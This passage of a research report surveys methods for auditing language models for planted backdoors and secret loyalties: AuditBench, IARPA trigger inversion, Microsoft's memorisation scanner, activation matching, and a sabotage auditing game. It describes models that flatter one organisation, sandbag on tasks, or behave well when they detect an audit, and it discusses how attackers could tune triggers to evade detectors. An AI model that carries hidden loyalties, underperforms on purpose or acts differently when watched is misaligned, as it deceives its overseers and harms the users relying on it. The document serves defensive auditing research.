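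One behaviour in AuditBench resembles a backdoor aimed at a single organisation. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and reading its activations did not help. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used that clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

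Auditors learned much less from Lamerton and Roger's models. The main test included direct questions, forced openings to the model's answers, and made-up user messages. Without information about the politician, the auditors found nothing in 1,350 answers from three sizes of model, even when they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful method worked in 17% of one model's answers, but most methods still revealed little or nothing.

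### Searching for the trigger

Auditors with access to a model's files can search for a trigger without waiting for a prompt to set it off. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2019. The programme developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but in large models the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a change in behaviour to the input that causes it. It was arguably the programme's most successful method, but it takes much more computing.

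Such a search is far harder in language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token triggers, and some triggers depend on meaning instead of exact words. Reese and colleagues consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem.

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 avoids most of that search. It relies on models' tendency to memorise training data, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. When prompted with the special markers that structure a chat, a poisoned model often outputs fragments of the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests how the model reacts to suspicious phrases in them. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. The scanner does not need the exact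 phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed answer, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies, but recovered a working trigger for most of them.

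Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. If it were only 1%, and one model in 1,000 on a public hub had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 11 clean models for every backdoored one it caught. That is tolerable for a first check if engineers can confirm each suspected trigger by trying it.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

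The researchers' own method needs a clean public model to compare with the suspect model. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. One test model recited a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The activations differed enormously on prompts containing the trigger. They also differed slightly more than usual on ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which could be enough to point an auditor towards the subject.

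The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the prompts most closely related to the backdoor came at the top. Across eight backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. However, they had added some prompts on subjects close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to contain. An auditor whose collection lacked such prompts would probably do worse.

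| Test | What the auditors had | What they found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's game | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts only for one | Hidden objective, by three of four teams | Not tested |
| UK game, before training the models | Weights and a weaker honest model | One of two saboteurs | Three of three honest models |
| UK game, after training the models | The same, plus some correct worked examples | One of two saboteurs | Two of three honest models |
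| AuditBench | Knowledge that every model hid something, and various tools | 36% of behaviours by chat, 58% with the best tool | Not tested |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Prompts only | Nothing without the politician's name, at most 17% of answers with it | None on three unaltered models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed answers | None on 13 clean models |
| Activation matching | Weights and a clean public model | Related prompts ranked well above chance for eight backdoors | Left to the auditor's judgement |

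Some studies report nearly perfect detection, but the researchers usually know the trigger beforehand. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), patterns in the activations of two models separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost every time. IARPA's researchers trained simple detectors called linear probes on labelled examples of both kinds. The probes were almost perfect when the attacker's chosen text always followed the trigger immediately, and noticeably weaker when it could appear later in the answer. These results help investigators understand a trigger they have already found.

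A test for the wrong sign can also miss a backdoor completely. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a secret Latin phrase. A probe that identifies a text's language from the model's activations still classified the text as English through most of the later stages of processing, even though the model was about to write French.

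### How a capable adversary would differ

In most of these tests, researchers planted the behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, so a behaviour that developed more gradually might be harder to find. The rules of the UK game also barred the saboteurs from training their models to defeat tools that read activations. A state could rebuild every published detector and keep adjusting its model until it passed them all.

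An attacker could also make a trigger more exact. Lamerton and Roger trained one model only on examples of the behaviour they wanted, and it misfired in 22% of conversations that resembled the trigger but lacked the essential condition. When they added examples of when to refuse, the rate fell to 1.5%. Tools that rely on near misses, such as Microsoft's scanner and activation matching, would have less evidence to use.

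But evading detection involves trade-offs for the attacker. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their activations close to a clean model's, they could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Subtle behaviour also takes more poisoned data. A fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the secret loyalty Lamerton and Roger trained into a model took about 60,000 conversations and appeared only 70% of the time. An outsider who plants text on public websites can't test the finished model against a detector before its release or correct it afterwards, so these methods of evasion mainly suit an insider or an intruder with lasting access.

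Experts disagree about whether anyone could build a model that schemes for a foreign government, but such a model would be harder to audit than any in these tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that did this for an attacker could behave well whenever it detected signs of an audit.

### Telling sabotage from ordinary error

IARPA's researchers found that models often develop weaknesses on their own that work just like planted triggers. They call these weaknesses natural Trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this without having tampered with anything. An auditor who finds a trigger therefore cannot assume that someone planted it.

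The same problem arises with secret loyalties. When Lamerton and Roger's auditing program was given both the politician and the condition, it drew loyal-looking answers from the smallest altered model in 40% of conversations. It also drew them from the unaltered version in 70%, because the prompts were extreme enough to produce such answers without a planted loyalty. To show that a loyalty had been planted, the researchers had to compare politicians. In one such test on a larger model, the chosen politician's name produced the behaviour 18% of the time, while four other names produced it 4–8% of the time. This comparison takes many more conversations when the auditor doesn't know which beneficiary or condition to test. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations.

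In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a sabotaged coding agent, the attackers keep the number of flaws within the normal range. Suppose an honest model leaves an exploitable flaw in one task out of 1,000, and tampering raises the overall rate by a tenth. By the formula for detecting a swapped model, testers would need to carefully review the code from about 640,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

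An altered model is much easier to detect if testers can guess the target. Suppose the flaws are concentrated on one contractor, and appear in one in ten of its tasks. Over 29 tasks that imitate the contractor's work, the altered model would have a 95% chance of leaving at least one flaw, compared with 3% for an unaltered model. An organisation that might be a target should therefore test a model on copies of its own files, with its own names and coding habits, as well as on public benchmarks.

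Even then, a higher rate of flaws for one customer could have an innocent cause, such as an unusual programming language. The training data may offer better evidence of intent. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. Five of the seven worst-rated conversations were poisoned when an eighth of the data was poisoned, and one of the three worst-rated was when the share was 3%. But these are very large shares. A random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly miss the 250 that were enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model, and Phantom Transfer showed that poisoned examples can look harmless enough to pass even a filter built with knowledge of the attack.

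Developers can sometimes repair a model without first establishing what went wrong. In the UK game, training on one correct example restored both saboteurs' full ability on the task. It also improved some honest models, which made it less useful as proof of sabotage. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution. It requires a correct answer to train on and a task on which the model is underperforming, so it would not remove a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. Reese and colleagues add that even after finding a backdoor, engineers cannot yet be sure of removing all of it without damaging the model. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that organisations also monitor models in use and limit what those models can do.
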